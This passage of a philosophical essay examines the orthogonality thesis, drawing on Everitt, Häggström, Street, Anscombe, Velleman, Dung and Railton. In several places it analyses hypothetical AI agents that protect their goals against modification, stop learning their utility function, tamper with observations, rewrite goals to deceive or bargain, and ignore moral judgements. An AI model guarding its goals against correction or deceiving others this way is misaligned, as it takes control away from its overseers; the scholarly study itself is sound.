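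In the staples example, ignoring γ and letting an agent that wants staples score one point for each, the three agents reach different decisions.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10,000 | 50,000 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 10,000 | 10,000 | Doesn't mind which |
| Realistic | 10,000 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent can do even better by giving itself a utility function that always equals 1. Its expected total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, which is 10 if γ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to make this change. Afterwards it has no interest in chess, and may care only about preventing anyone from changing the function back. A realistic program would foresee that its later self would win fewer games, so it would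 not use the bug.

An ignorant agent may damage its own goal by accident. It is like a man who plans to drive home after a party and has the right aim, but doesn't allow for how drinking will affect his driving.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later gives itself will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. It may rewrite its code to run faster, but it won't make itself worse at pursuing its goal. The proof assumes that the agent knows how each action will modify it, that nobody else modifies it, and that its observations don't depend on the modifications themselves. The last assumption excludes a world where other agents can see its goal and react to it. The result covers only changes to the agent, so a realistic agent might still tamper with its observations, as Ring and Orseau's agents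 did with the delusion box.

Dennis points out that a real agent that would never knowingly change its goal might still change it by accident, because no model of the world is perfect. It might also save time by choosing the first option that looks good enough, without checking what that option would do to its goal. Goal-content integrity gives an agent a reason to protect its goal, but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

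The theorem also can't show that an intelligent agent has to be realistic in this sense. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well as judged by their original goal, because they defined realistic agents that way. But the hedonistic agent doesn't give critics of orthogonality much support. It gives up its goal because another is easier to satisfy, and would give up a good goal just as readily as a pointless one. If we designed a fourth agent to judge every change by how worthwhile the new goal was, its final goal would be to pursue what was worthwhile, and it would have no reason to give that up.

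### When changing a goal serves it

A paperclip maximizer will accept a new goal if it expects the change to produce more paperclips. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer and reads its goal in its source code. If the maximizer adopts the captor's goal, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximizer agrees because adopting the new goal will result in more paperclips.

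*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes three conditions that hold in most cases where an agent would change its own final goal. The agent expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal.

A promise is the simplest case. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can make 1,000 paperclips with Alice's steel but only 100 without it. It promises to pay her afterward, which would leave it with 200 fewer paperclips. But once it has the steel, it will end up with more paperclips if it doesn't pay. Alice foresees this and refuses, so it makes only 100. It could instead rewrite its utility function, where Alice can see, so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 500 paperclips. Alice can then trust it with the steel, and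 it pays her and ends up with 800 paperclips, a gain of 700 by its original goal.

An agent might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody tries to blackmail it. But it won't necessarily make itself honest in everything. Miller and colleagues describe an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if it can't tell which it faces, it will only raid the fields. If the agent can't lie, it will say so whenever the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the agent loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, it will lose 50 on average if it can't lie, but always 20 if it is a known liar.

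In one strange example, a paperclip maximizer expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself detest green paperclips. The enemies then produce green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

A series of such changes can also turn a goal into its opposite. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each agrees to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally to build trust. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although at every step it followed the goal it had at the time. It could have resolved at the start never to accept a change that was bad by the standard of its original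 goal, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

Miller and colleagues think an agent with no serious rivals would have little reason to change its goal. If it were one of many equally matched agents struggling to survive, it might have to replace nearly all of its goal with whatever led the others to treat it best. They think this refutes a strong orthogonality thesis, which says goals and intelligence can combine freely in any environment, but not a weaker one that requires only some suitable environment. Both theses differ from the versions described on Arbital.

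These cases show that an intelligent agent's goals may be unstable, but the agents in them aren't correcting a mistake. The captured maximizer agrees to change its goal because it is offered the heap, and the same offer would have persuaded it if its captor had wanted to cause as much suffering as possible. The new goal depends on who is in a position to bargain or threaten.

### What would count as a goal failing

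Haugeland's existential commitment is the readiness to give up even a framework that persistently fails. Astronomers could tell that their theory was failing because Mercury's orbit did not match its predictions. It is harder to say what would show that a final goal was failing, so it is unclear whether existential commitment could lead an agent to correct one.

Theories and goals differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. An agent should correct a theory that doesn't match the world, just as it should correct a map that shows a bridge where there is none. A goal is more like an architect's drawing of an unbuilt bridge, where the mismatch is a reason to build the bridge. A shortage of paperclips therefore gives a paperclip maximizer a reason to make some, but no reason to doubt its goal.

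Persistent frustration of a goal looks more like failure. Suppose every paperclip the maximizer makes crumbles within a day. It would suspect its alloys first, then its understanding of chemistry, and finally its understanding of physics, and it might give up one theory after another as readily as Haugeland would want. But the crumbling is a problem only because the maximizer still wants paperclips. If it eventually proved that no paperclip could last, it would learn only that it couldn't achieve its goal.

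A goal can also fail by conflicting with another goal. A man may want to be both a great violinist and a good father, and find over ten years that everything he tries for the sake of one harms the other. If he finally gives up the violin, his change resembles a scientific crisis, because repeated failure has made him abandon something he had organized his life around. A machine with several final goals could go through the same thing, but one that wants only paperclips could not, because it has no other final goal for paperclips to conflict with.

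Disappointment may be the closest human equivalent of an observation that contradicts a theory. A stamp collector who spends thirty years completing a set and then feels nothing may well conclude that she was wrong to want it. But that conclusion makes sense only if she wanted the set partly for the satisfaction, or took the satisfaction she expected as a sign that the set was worth having. A maximizer that wants paperclips, and not the pleasure of making them, has no such expectation, so it can't be disappointed in this way.

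A goal might instead be wrong by some standard that doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Existential commitment might make an agent ready to respond to such a standard, but it wouldn't create the standard or reveal what it was.

### Whether protecting a goal damages other thinking

Deutsch thinks that keeping a goal beyond criticism makes people less capable. He claims that when they force their creativity into a single obsessive channel, they become worse at overcoming difficulties they didn't foresee. This implies that a maximizer that protected its goal would be worse at planning, which is the kind of claim about ability that the case against orthogonality requires.

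His evidence is that prehistoric people had brains capable of innovation for hundreds of thousands of years but hardly innovated at all. He thinks this was because their cultures trained children to dread anything new. Even if he is right, those cultures discouraged new tools as well as new aims, whereas a paperclip maximizer would welcome new tools. The English clockmaker John Harrison spent most of his working life trying to find a way to determine longitude at sea, and invented the bimetallic strip and the caged roller bearing along the way. Harrison was free to question his aim, so he isn't a perfect test, but his devotion to it doesn't seem to have made him less inventive.

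Whether protecting a goal does harm depends on how the agent does it. If it refused to have any thought that might count against the goal, it would understand other things less well too. A man who can't bear to ask whether his business is failing also has to avoid his accounts and his competitors' prices, so he will be slow to see a bankruptcy coming. A maximizer that couldn't consider the case against paperclips wouldn't be able to predict when a government would find that case convincing and close its factories. Deutsch says that a general intelligence must have the whole space of ideas open to it, and this is a sound objection to protecting a goal in this way.

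But the agent could also consider every argument without letting any conclusion change its goal. A paperclip maximizer of this kind could write the best essay ever written against making paperclips, work out which readers it would persuade, and continue making paperclips. Its predictions needn't suffer, because it can still examine any idea.

Deutsch would object that this still separates goals from other ideas, when people often solve a problem by changing what they are trying to do. That is true of intermediate aims. An agent trying to bend wire into paperclips faster may do better to stamp them out of sheet metal instead, and a maximizer can make that change. To show that its protected goal limits it, Deutsch would need a problem that the maximizer could solve only by giving up paperclips. Apart from bargains like the one with the captor, giving up paperclips would solve none of its problems.

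He also argues that, without running a general intelligence, nobody could prove what it will never think. But a program can think unpredictably and still never overwrite a particular file. That protects a goal only if the goal has its own file. Taylor suspects that many capable minds don't separate their goals from the rest of their thinking. In such a mind, it may be impossible to protect the goal without also freezing other parts of its thinking.

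Even an agent that keeps its goal separate will sometimes forgo greater intelligence to protect that goal. Suppose a redesign would make the maximizer much more intelligent and raise its output from 1,000 paperclips a year to 1,500, but has a probability p of scrambling its goal, after which it would make none. Its expected output after the redesign is (1 − p) × 1,500, so it should refuse if p is more than one-third. An agent that didn't care about keeping its goal could accept the redesign whatever the value of p, and might end up more intelligent as a result.

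Everitt and colleagues mention two further problems. If designers build an agent to learn its utility function gradually, a realistic agent will want to stop learning and keep the function it currently has. And if they make it try random actions so that it doesn't settle on a false picture of the world, it may switch off this exploration because exploring usually lowers its expected utility. Of their results, this one comes closest to supporting Deutsch, since the agent disables something that would have corrected its beliefs. But the agent makes this mistake because it underestimates how much it has left to learn. An agent that better understood its own ignorance would keep exploring, even if it wanted only paperclips.

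These disadvantages do not depend on what the goal is. A machine that wanted only human happiness would refuse the same redesign at the same odds and have the same reason to stop learning. If the disadvantages turned out to be large, the most intelligent agents might be those that left their goals open to change, but they would be no more likely to keep a humane goal than the goal of making paperclips. Intelligence would make an agent less likely to want paperclips in particular only if the agent had some way to tell worse goals from better ones when it reflected on them.

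## Whether a final goal can be correct or mistaken

An agent can tell better final goals from worse ones only if some really are better. Two people who disagree about how many moons Saturn has can't both be right, even if neither ever finds out. Two people who disagree about whether chess is more fun than draughts may just have different tastes. If disagreements about final goals are like the one about Saturn, an agent that cares about getting things right has something to investigate, and the paperclip maximizer's goal may be a mistake. If they are only differences in taste, the maximizer can care about truth as much as any astronomer and never discover a fact that shows its goal is mistaken.

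Even if a standard for goals existed, it could correct an agent only if the agent could discover it and the discovery changed what the agent wanted. Some philosophers argue from the nature of wanting that such a standard exists and meets both conditions, while others argue for the same conclusion from the existence of moral truths.

### Hume and Street

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that a passion such as thirst can't be true or false because, unlike a belief about the weather, it doesn't represent anything. He allowed that we can loosely call a passion unreasonable in two cases. A woman may long for the wine in a bottle that is empty, or she may want to drink from a flask because she has mistaken poison for medicine. In both cases, her belief is mistaken, and her desire will go when she corrects it. A final goal that doesn't rest on a false belief can't be criticized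 in this way.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's view but points out that the thesis is narrower. Hume was writing about reason and morality, while the thesis concerns only an agent's goals and how efficiently it reaches them. The thesis follows fairly easily if Hume was right, but it may be true even if he was wrong. Bostrom notes that even if some beliefs can motivate an agent without a desire, the agent might also have standing desires strong enough to override them.

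Sharon Street's view in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) leaves more room for error than Hume's. She holds that an agent's reasons are whatever follows from the agent's own values together with the other facts. A magistrate who values equal treatment may give longer sentences to people with foreign accents without noticing. He is mistaken by his own standard, and would be even if all his colleagues did the same. But an agent that wants only to maximize paperclips has no other value by which to judge that goal. On Street's view, nothing makes an agent's starting values correct, and a different evolutionary history or upbringing would have produced different ones. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people.

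Her best-known argument for this view is in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Evolution has strongly influenced what people care about. Parents who looked after their children left more descendants, whether or not children's welfare matters independently of what anyone values. Someone who believes in independent truths about value then has to choose between two explanations. If evolution had no connection with those truths, human values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. If evolution favoured ancestors who could detect those truths, it is hard to see how detecting them helped, since caring for children helps them survive whether or not their parents detect any such truths.

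Realists often reply that evolution also gave people a general ability to reason, which they have used to discover much mathematics that never helped anyone survive, and that people might have discovered truths about value in the same way. The reply shows that such knowledge is possible, but mathematicians can check one another's proofs, and it is less clear how anyone could check claims about value. A machine would face a version of Street's problem too, because its first values would come from training that rewarded whatever its trainers happened to want.

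On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate a view like Street's with a story about alien birds that feel a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones, so thirteen is correct and nine isn't. One bird explains that this is a true answer to a question birds ask by nature, and that a species with nine stones in its nests isn't disagreeing, because it never asks the question. She compares this to humour, where another species could learn exactly which jokes the birds find funny without being amused by any of them. A paperclip maximizer could similarly agree that paperclips aren't worth wanting, in the human sense of those words, and find the fact uninteresting.

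The story is persuasive partly because no reader thinks the number of stones matters. If the birds had felt that agony was bad, many readers would find it harder to accept that this was only the answer to a question that birds happened to ask. The story clearly shows what it would be like for values to depend on the valuer, but a realist can accept that the value of stones and jokes depends on the valuer while denying that the badness of agony does.

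### The saucer of mud

Some philosophers think an agent takes a position on what is good simply by wanting something. On this view, called the guise of the good, whatever a person desires or pursues seems good to her in some respect. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, traces the idea back to Plato's early dialogues. Its most famous modern defence is in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957).

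Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, though not for any purpose. A listener would naturally try to find out what he sees in it. If he answers that philosophers have shown that people can want anything, and that he happens to want this, Anscombe thinks he is talking "fair nonsense". He may be wrong that the mud has the quality he sees in it, but *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes a further condition, that this quality "must really be one of the many forms of good".

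If Anscombe is right, the maximizer can't want paperclips without seeing something good in them, and it could be mistaken about that. Tenenbaum explains the appeal of this view by describing action as aiming at the good much as belief aims at the truth. On that account, acting for bad reasons violates a standard that comes with acting, just as believing on poor evidence violates one that comes with believing. An agent that cared about getting things right would then have to care about whether its ends were good.

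"Good" in this argument doesn't mean morally good. Tenenbaum points out that a psychopath fits the view if he sees something good in money or power. The argument would therefore need a further claim about which things are good before it could show that an intelligent agent would be kind.

Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, thinks Anscombe's mud example gets its force from grammar. Someone who says "I want a fish" in a restaurant wants to eat one, and someone who says it on a river bank wants to catch one. Listeners can complete the sentence because they know what people usually do with fish. They can't do this when a man says he wants a saucer of mud, so they don't know what he is asking for. If he says he wants someone to bring him one and place it in his hands, they know exactly what he wants, and so they can tell he is strange. Lenman concludes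 that Anscombe confuses being unable to see why anyone would want a thing with being unable to understand what he wants.

This seems right, and it answers the charge that the maximizer's goal is nonsense. Wanting there to be as many paperclips as possible is strange but clear. Tenenbaum makes the same point about grammar but notes that it doesn't deal with other examples, such as a man who counts blades of grass for no reason or one who drinks coffee for the love of Sophocles. In those cases an opponent of the guise of the good has to insist that the desire is odd but possible, while a defender can insist that it is impossible.

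### Radio Man

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a purer case in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). Whenever Radio Man sees that a radio is off, he is disposed to turn it on. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thought that this state might explain why Radio Man turned on a particular radio but that "it does not make the act sensible". In Quinn's view, it doesn't give Radio Man even a weak reason to turn the radio on.

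Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, describe Radio Man in more detail. He acts on his beliefs, so his movements aren't just spasms. He will go into a room because he thinks there are radios in it, and stay out if he thinks somebody has wired them to explosives. But he never feels drawn to a silent radio or pleased when he has switched one on. He has to learn about his own disposition by watching what he does. If he asked himself why he was spending his afternoon this way, he would find nothing in its favor. Smithies and Weiss think desires give people reasons only because they are dispositions to feel attracted to things, so they conclude that Radio Man doesn't even *want* to turn on radios.

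Like Radio Man, the maximizer is described as having a disposition that works through its beliefs, with no mention of feeling. But it wouldn't share his bewilderment. Radio Man is otherwise an ordinary person with ordinary interests, and he finds his behaviour pointless when he judges it by those interests. The maximizer has no other final goals by which to judge its behaviour. It may also know its goal directly, by reading its own code, and it has an instrumental reason to keep that goal.

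Quinn could answer that if Radio Man built a worldwide organization for turning on radios, and took care that nobody cured him, his behaviour would be better planned but no more sensible. That seems true if we start from Quinn's verdict on the single radio. Lenman thinks we shouldn't start there, because we can't learn what valuing is by studying one isolated desire. An ordinary man turns on a radio because he expects the music to please him. He also wants a life with some pleasure in it, fears regretting a life without any, and doesn't want other people to find him joyless. Lenman suggests that reasons are what a rich and stable pattern of desires looks like to the person who has them.

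This defence helps the maximizer less than we might expect. Lenman remarks that a creature with only one desire, such as to go on eating plankton, would probably never form the concept of a reason. The maximizer has only one final desire, but it would have many instrumental ones, and it would need the concept of a reason to predict what people will do. It might therefore understand reasons the way an anthropologist understands a taboo she doesn't follow.

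If Quinn's verdict applies to the maximizer, it is only disposed to make paperclips. Philosophers disagree about what desires are, and Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, identify the two main conceptions as motivational states and positive evaluations. On the second conception, the maximizer may not want anything, but it would still turn the steel into paperclips. Armstrong counts an agent as having a goal if it arrives at similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream as a goal. Dung also uses a deflationary notion, on which attributing a goal means describing a pattern in behaviour. A superintelligent Radio Man would meet both definitions, because he would protect the power stations and try to stop people from switching their radios off again.

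Smithies and Weiss themselves say that a creature with no feelings could have states that motivate it exactly as ours do. A critic who thinks the maximizer's lack of real desire matters to the orthogonality thesis would have to show, against this, that a creature with only such states would plan less well than one with real desires.

### Velleman's reply

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, argues that even ordinary human wanting involves no judgement of value. He grants that a person who wants something regards it as "to be brought about", and he lets philosophers call this regarding it as good. But the phrase then describes only the kind of attitude she has, not a judgement that the thing is good. He adds that young children want things long before they have the idea that something can be worth wanting, and that adults teach them this idea by disciplining the desires they already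 have.

Velleman supports his view by comparing desire with belief. Believing something involves regarding it as true, but so does assuming it for the sake of argument or daydreaming about it. A belief differs from these in how the mind regulates it. A person keeps an assumption while it is useful to the argument and a daydream while she enjoys it, but she keeps a belief only until the evidence seems to go against it. In this sense, belief aims at the truth. If desire aimed at the good in the same way, people would have to regulate their desires to want only what was really worth bringing about.

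Velleman doesn't think they do. He thinks desire differs from other attitudes of its kind, such as wishing, because it aims only at the attainable. A man can wish that he had been born in ancient Athens, but he can't desire it, at least as Velleman uses the word, because he knows it is impossible. Nor can he desire what he knows has already happened. On this account, the maximizer can desire more paperclips as long as it is possible to make more, whether or not paperclips are valuable.

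The main evidence that desire does not aim at the good is that people can want things because they are bad. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because the sentence shows that the belief would be false. If desire aimed at the good, wanting something because it is bad would be just as impossible. But in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan responds to his defeat by crying, "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe thought we could make sense of this if Satan saw goodness as slavish and valued his freedom from it. Velleman objects that this would be "a rather sappy Satan" who pursues liberty and glory, whereas a real Satan wants evil knowing that it is evil.

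Velleman's other example is a man in despair who stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes his crockery. He does it because it seems utterly worthless, and he would stop if he thought it would do him good. Velleman thinks the man still acts for a reason, since worthless actions make sense in light of despair.

Tenenbaum and other defenders of the guise of the good answer these cases by identifying desires with appearances of goodness rather than beliefs about it. An appearance can persist without belief, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where two lines of equal length still look unequal to somebody who has measured them. The philosopher Gary Watson imagined a squash player who has just lost and feels an urge to smash his opponent with his racket. The blow may briefly seem good to him, although he doesn't believe there is anything good about it. We could describe Satan and the man in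 despair the same way.

This answer may well save the guise of the good, but it makes the view much less useful as an argument against the maximizer. If a desire were a belief that its object was good, an agent that cared about truth would lose the desire when it learned that the belief was false. If a desire is an appearance, it can persist after that discovery, as a visual illusion can persist after measurement shows it to be false. The maximizer might find out that paperclips have no value and still be drawn to them. A critic could say that it ought then to act on what it knows rather than on the attraction. But Tenenbaum allows that people can act against their considered judgement, even if doing so is irrational, and the critic's argument requires an agent that cannot do this.

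### Moral realism and motivation

Dung attributes another argument, which doesn't depend on what wanting is, to Häggström (2018). That paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the standard theory of what an advanced AI would want.

1. There are objective moral truths. This is moral realism.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
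3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. This is a strong form of moral internalism.
4. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to act morally.

In his later reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström (2021) counts himself among those who have made the argument for AI risk that relies on the orthogonality thesis, so he isn't a straightforward opponent of the thesis.

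Dung notes that the premises are respectable. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, against 25.88% for anti-realism. They were more evenly divided on internalism, with 41.18% for it and 44.80% for externalism, its rival. If views on the two questions were independent, about 27% of the specialists would hold both realism and internalism. The real figure is probably lower because, according to Dung, realists are more likely to be externalists. The survey didn't cover moral scepticism, but Dung says scepticism plays only a minor role in current debates.

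The second premise is open to doubt even if realism is true. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, observes that Bostrom needs to claim only that great intelligence might not bring true beliefs on every subject, which is harder to refute than the claim that a superintelligence would never acquire true moral beliefs. A realist can answer that a machine able to take over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics, and that if it can discover truths about numbers, which nobody can see or touch, it should also be able to discover moral truths. This reply is fair if moral truths resemble mathematical ones, but Gibbard's Caligula example suggests that a false moral view, unlike a false theorem, needn't lead to a contradiction.

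Many internalists also accept only a weaker version of the third premise. They hold that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational in some demanding sense, and a paperclip maximizer might be neither. Others hold that the motivation can be outweighed. Suppose the maximizer judges that it ought to spare a town, and this judgement moves it as strongly as the prospect of 1,000 paperclips would. If the town contains enough steel for a million paperclips, the maximizer will demolish it despite some reluctance.

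### Dung's reply

Dung sets these doubts aside and grants the strong form of internalism. He argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow, because internalism is a claim about when we may describe somebody as making a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral thinking will cause.

He explains this with the amoralist, a standard example in debates about internalism. The amoralist might be a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives her friends wise advice, but never feels any inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do anything. Some say that she uses "ought" in what Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, as when someone calls a painting "important" and means only that critics do. Others say that she hasn't fully mastered moral words. Both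 explanations rest on her lack of motivation, and neither implies that she is less intelligent.

The same applies to a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that the announcement wasn't a sincere moral judgement, not that such a machine is impossible. Dung remarks that this "is not comforting". Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about a machine that wants tiny titanium cubes. It could get top marks in an ethics exam, because it could calculate which action was best, but it would choose its own actions by calculating which would produce the most cubes.

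A realist might try to recover the argument by appealing to knowledge. If the machine doesn't sincerely judge that killing is wrong, it doesn't know that killing is wrong, so it has missed a truth. A superintelligence is supposed to be better than us at finding truths, so perhaps this machine isn't a superintelligence.

But it would be hard to say what the maximizer had failed to find out. It can tell which acts people have most reason to call wrong, and predict how the wisest of them would decide cases that nobody has yet considered. The realist has defined moral knowledge to require a motivation that the maximizer lacks, one that would turn these answers into moral judgements. If that motivation is all it lacks, the missing knowledge makes no difference to its plans.

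We can also imagine combining two systems. One makes sincere moral judgements and is motivated by them, but it can act only by answering questions. The other plans the production of paperclips, consults the first whenever it needs to know how decent people will behave, and ignores its pleas to stop. The combined system would have access to every moral truth, but none of them would control what it did, even though internalism is true of the first system.

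Armstrong's way of testing such claims suggests how much a realist would have to prove. If no highly intelligent agent could pursue a certain goal, then a human society could not build an agent that pursued it, even with a million years, vast resources and the strongest possible motive, such as a threat from a powerful and truthful being to destroy everyone unless they produced the design. It is hard to believe that the engineers would fail because each version of the machine understood ethics too well to pursue the goal. Armstrong deliberately leaves the debate about moral realism aside, and he thinks studying increasingly capable artificial agents may show which of them can be moved by moral arguments.

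An internalist could still make the causal claim that a system that wasn't moved by moral considerations would never become good at recognizing them, just as a person who finds nothing funny might learn some rules about jokes but misjudge each new one. Peter Railton makes a similar causal claim when he suggests that machines may learn moral sensitivity along with their other abilities. His suggestion would need evidence about learning, because it doesn't follow from the meaning of "ought".

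### Reasons for belief and reasons for action

In *The Normative Web* (2007), the philosopher Terence Cuneo defends moral realism by comparing moral facts with epistemic facts, which are facts about what people have reason to believe. His central argument is that if there were no moral facts, there would be no epistemic facts, and since there are epistemic facts, there are also moral facts.

The first premise rests on the similarity between moral and epistemic facts. People who reject moral facts object that such facts would give us reasons whether or not we wanted to be moral, that science has no place for them, and that people never stop disagreeing about them. Cuneo replies that the same objections apply to epistemic facts. The fossil record gives a man reason to believe that the earth is very old even if he would prefer it to be young, and a physicist who listed all the particles in the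 fossils wouldn't find that reason among them. As for the second premise, anyone who denies that there are reasons for belief can't consistently claim that we have reason to believe the denial.

This comparison is a problem for the paperclip reply because the maximizer in that reply cares about truth. When it found three records that a dead clerk had brown eyes, it had a reason to believe them, although nothing it wanted depended on the clerk's eye color. Suppose it now learns that melting down a bridge will drown forty people. Its defender says this gives it no reason to leave the bridge alone because it doesn't care about people, but it didn't care about the clerk's eyes either. If its reason to believe the records holds whatever it wants, the defender needs to explain why a reason to leave the bridge alone wouldn't.

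A defender can answer that the records make it probable that the clerk's eyes were brown, and that this is an ordinary fact about evidence. Nothing about the drowning makes sparing the bridge probable in the same way. Cuneo's supporters would say this answer is incomplete, because a person can accept that a belief is probable and still ask why she should believe what is probable.

Velleman's comparison of belief with desire suggests a better answer to that question. An attitude that the mind didn't regulate by evidence wouldn't be a belief, so an agent with beliefs is already subject to a standard of truth. Desire has no such connection with the good, so wanting something brings no comparable standard for what is worth wanting. If Velleman is right, the defender isn't being arbitrary. Velleman later proposed that action does have an aim, which Tenenbaum reports as conscious control of one's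 behaviour, but the maximizer would have no difficulty achieving it.

Supporters of the guise of the good would reject this answer because they think action aims at the good as belief aims at the truth. Cuneo could also reply that the nature of belief may explain why a believer has to follow the evidence, but perhaps not why anyone should be a believer rather than something slightly different that follows the evidence except about dead clerks.

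Even if Cuneo's argument succeeds, it establishes only that there are moral facts, which is the first premise of the argument from moral realism. It doesn't show that an agent able to respond to reasons for belief can also respond to reasons for action. A weather-forecasting program revises its probabilities when new readings arrive, but if it predicted a deadly flood, it would do nothing to help the people in the valley, because its creators built it to respond only to evidence.

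A maximizer might go further than the program and accept Cuneo's conclusion. It could read *The Normative Web*, find no flaw, and come to believe that everyone, itself included, has a reason to leave the bridge alone. It would have formed this belief by responding properly to reasons for belief. To act on it, the maximizer would also need a tendency to do what it believes it has reason to do. A realist can say that an agent without this tendency is making a serious mistake. But the agent's beliefs may all be true, and its plans may all serve its goal.

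The two kinds of failure also affect the maximizer differently. If it ignores evidence about an alloy, its paperclips will snap and it will have to find out why, which could lead it to correct the mistake. Ignoring its reason to spare the bridge gets it the steel, so no loss of paperclips would lead it to correct that mistake. A critic who expects an intelligent agent to correct both has to show that whatever makes a mind sensitive to evidence also makes it sensitive to reasons for action, which is a claim about how minds develop.

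## Whether good judgement and good goals are learned together

Children learn to predict other people and to treat them decently over the same few years. If the two depend on the same abilities, a machine that learned to get things right would probably also come to care about people's interests. A brilliant machine with a pointless or cruel goal would still be possible, but people would be unlikely to build one by accident.

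### Railton's hypothesis

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests there may be a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to what matters ethically in a situation, such as harm or unfairness. On the opposite view, engineers could build a general intelligence first, add ethics afterwards, and then remove the ethics without making the machine think any worse. If Railton's hypothesis is true, removing the ethics would seriously damage the machine's ability to solve problems.

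Railton's argument starts with infants, who have to predict the people around them because those people affect their lives more than anything else does. An infant may at first assume that others want what she wants, but she predicts them better once she represents their wants and beliefs separately from her own. Learning to predict accurately therefore gives her a picture of the world that isn't centred on herself, and ethical judgement requires the same sort of picture. Railton cites research in which children who understand other minds better also get on better with their peers. At three or four, children in a range of cultures will resist an adult's rule that seems harmful or unfair, and will give that as their reason.

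Railton adds that learning requires trust. An infant can't check whether her senses are reliable without using them, so she has to rely on them first and correct them later. Similarly, if she trusted only people who had already proved reliable, she would never have the experiences that could show her whom to trust. Railton concludes that a readiness to trust and cooperate is as much a part of human learning as perception or memory. In their second year, children will try to help a stranger finish a task without being promised a reward.

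Railton also reports informal polls of his students at the University of Michigan about a runaway trolley that is going to kill five workers. In one case, you can stop it by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track and die. Between 60% and 70% of students say you shouldn't. In another, you can wave the five workers off the track, but another man will see you waving, step in front of the trolley and die. Between 70% and 90% say you should wave. Each gesture saves five people and kills one, but most students say they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, and few say the same about waving. Railton suspects that they judge an act partly by imagining what sort of person would do it, using the same understanding of people that helps them predict behaviour.

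This is some evidence that people use their general intelligence to make moral judgements, but it doesn't show that anyone with enough general intelligence will act on those judgements. Railton counts a machine as sensitive to ethics only if it both detects what matters ethically and responds appropriately. To do this without human feelings, he says, it would have to model other agents' states and give "intrinsic weight" to their goals. The need for accurate predictions explains why it would build the model, but not why it would give the goals any weight, since a fraudster also has to know what his victims want.

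Dung, replying to Railton, makes the same distinction between understanding morality and being motivated by it. Railton's case for a link between the two therefore depends heavily on his evidence that people who lack moral concern also think less well.

### The evidence from psychopathy

Research that Railton cites suggests that psychopaths have serious problems with attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing harm, even to themselves, unlike the brilliant and perfectly controlled psychopaths often seen in films. This would help explain why they find it hard to keep to long-term plans. He also cites a 2018 study of psychopathic men whose title reports "Deficits in General Mental Ability, Not Emotion Perception".

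The connection with general intelligence looks weak, however. In a 2019 meta-analysis, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence, which accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in intelligence. Some psychopathic traits were associated with slightly higher intelligence. Psychopathy may still impair attention and impulse control in ways that intelligence tests mostly miss, but these results give little support to the idea that a mind without moral concern must be much less intelligent.

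Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that good thinking depends on moral concern, because one fault in the brain might damage both. A machine might lack moral concern without having the fault that impairs a psychopath's attention.

Railton accepts that Machiavellian people, who manipulate others for their own advantage, can be quite intelligent and successful, but he replies that they exploit communities they couldn't have built. People learn most of what they know from others, and a community in which everyone schemed would learn much less. Similarly, self-driving cars that shared their data would learn to drive safely sooner than cars that didn't.

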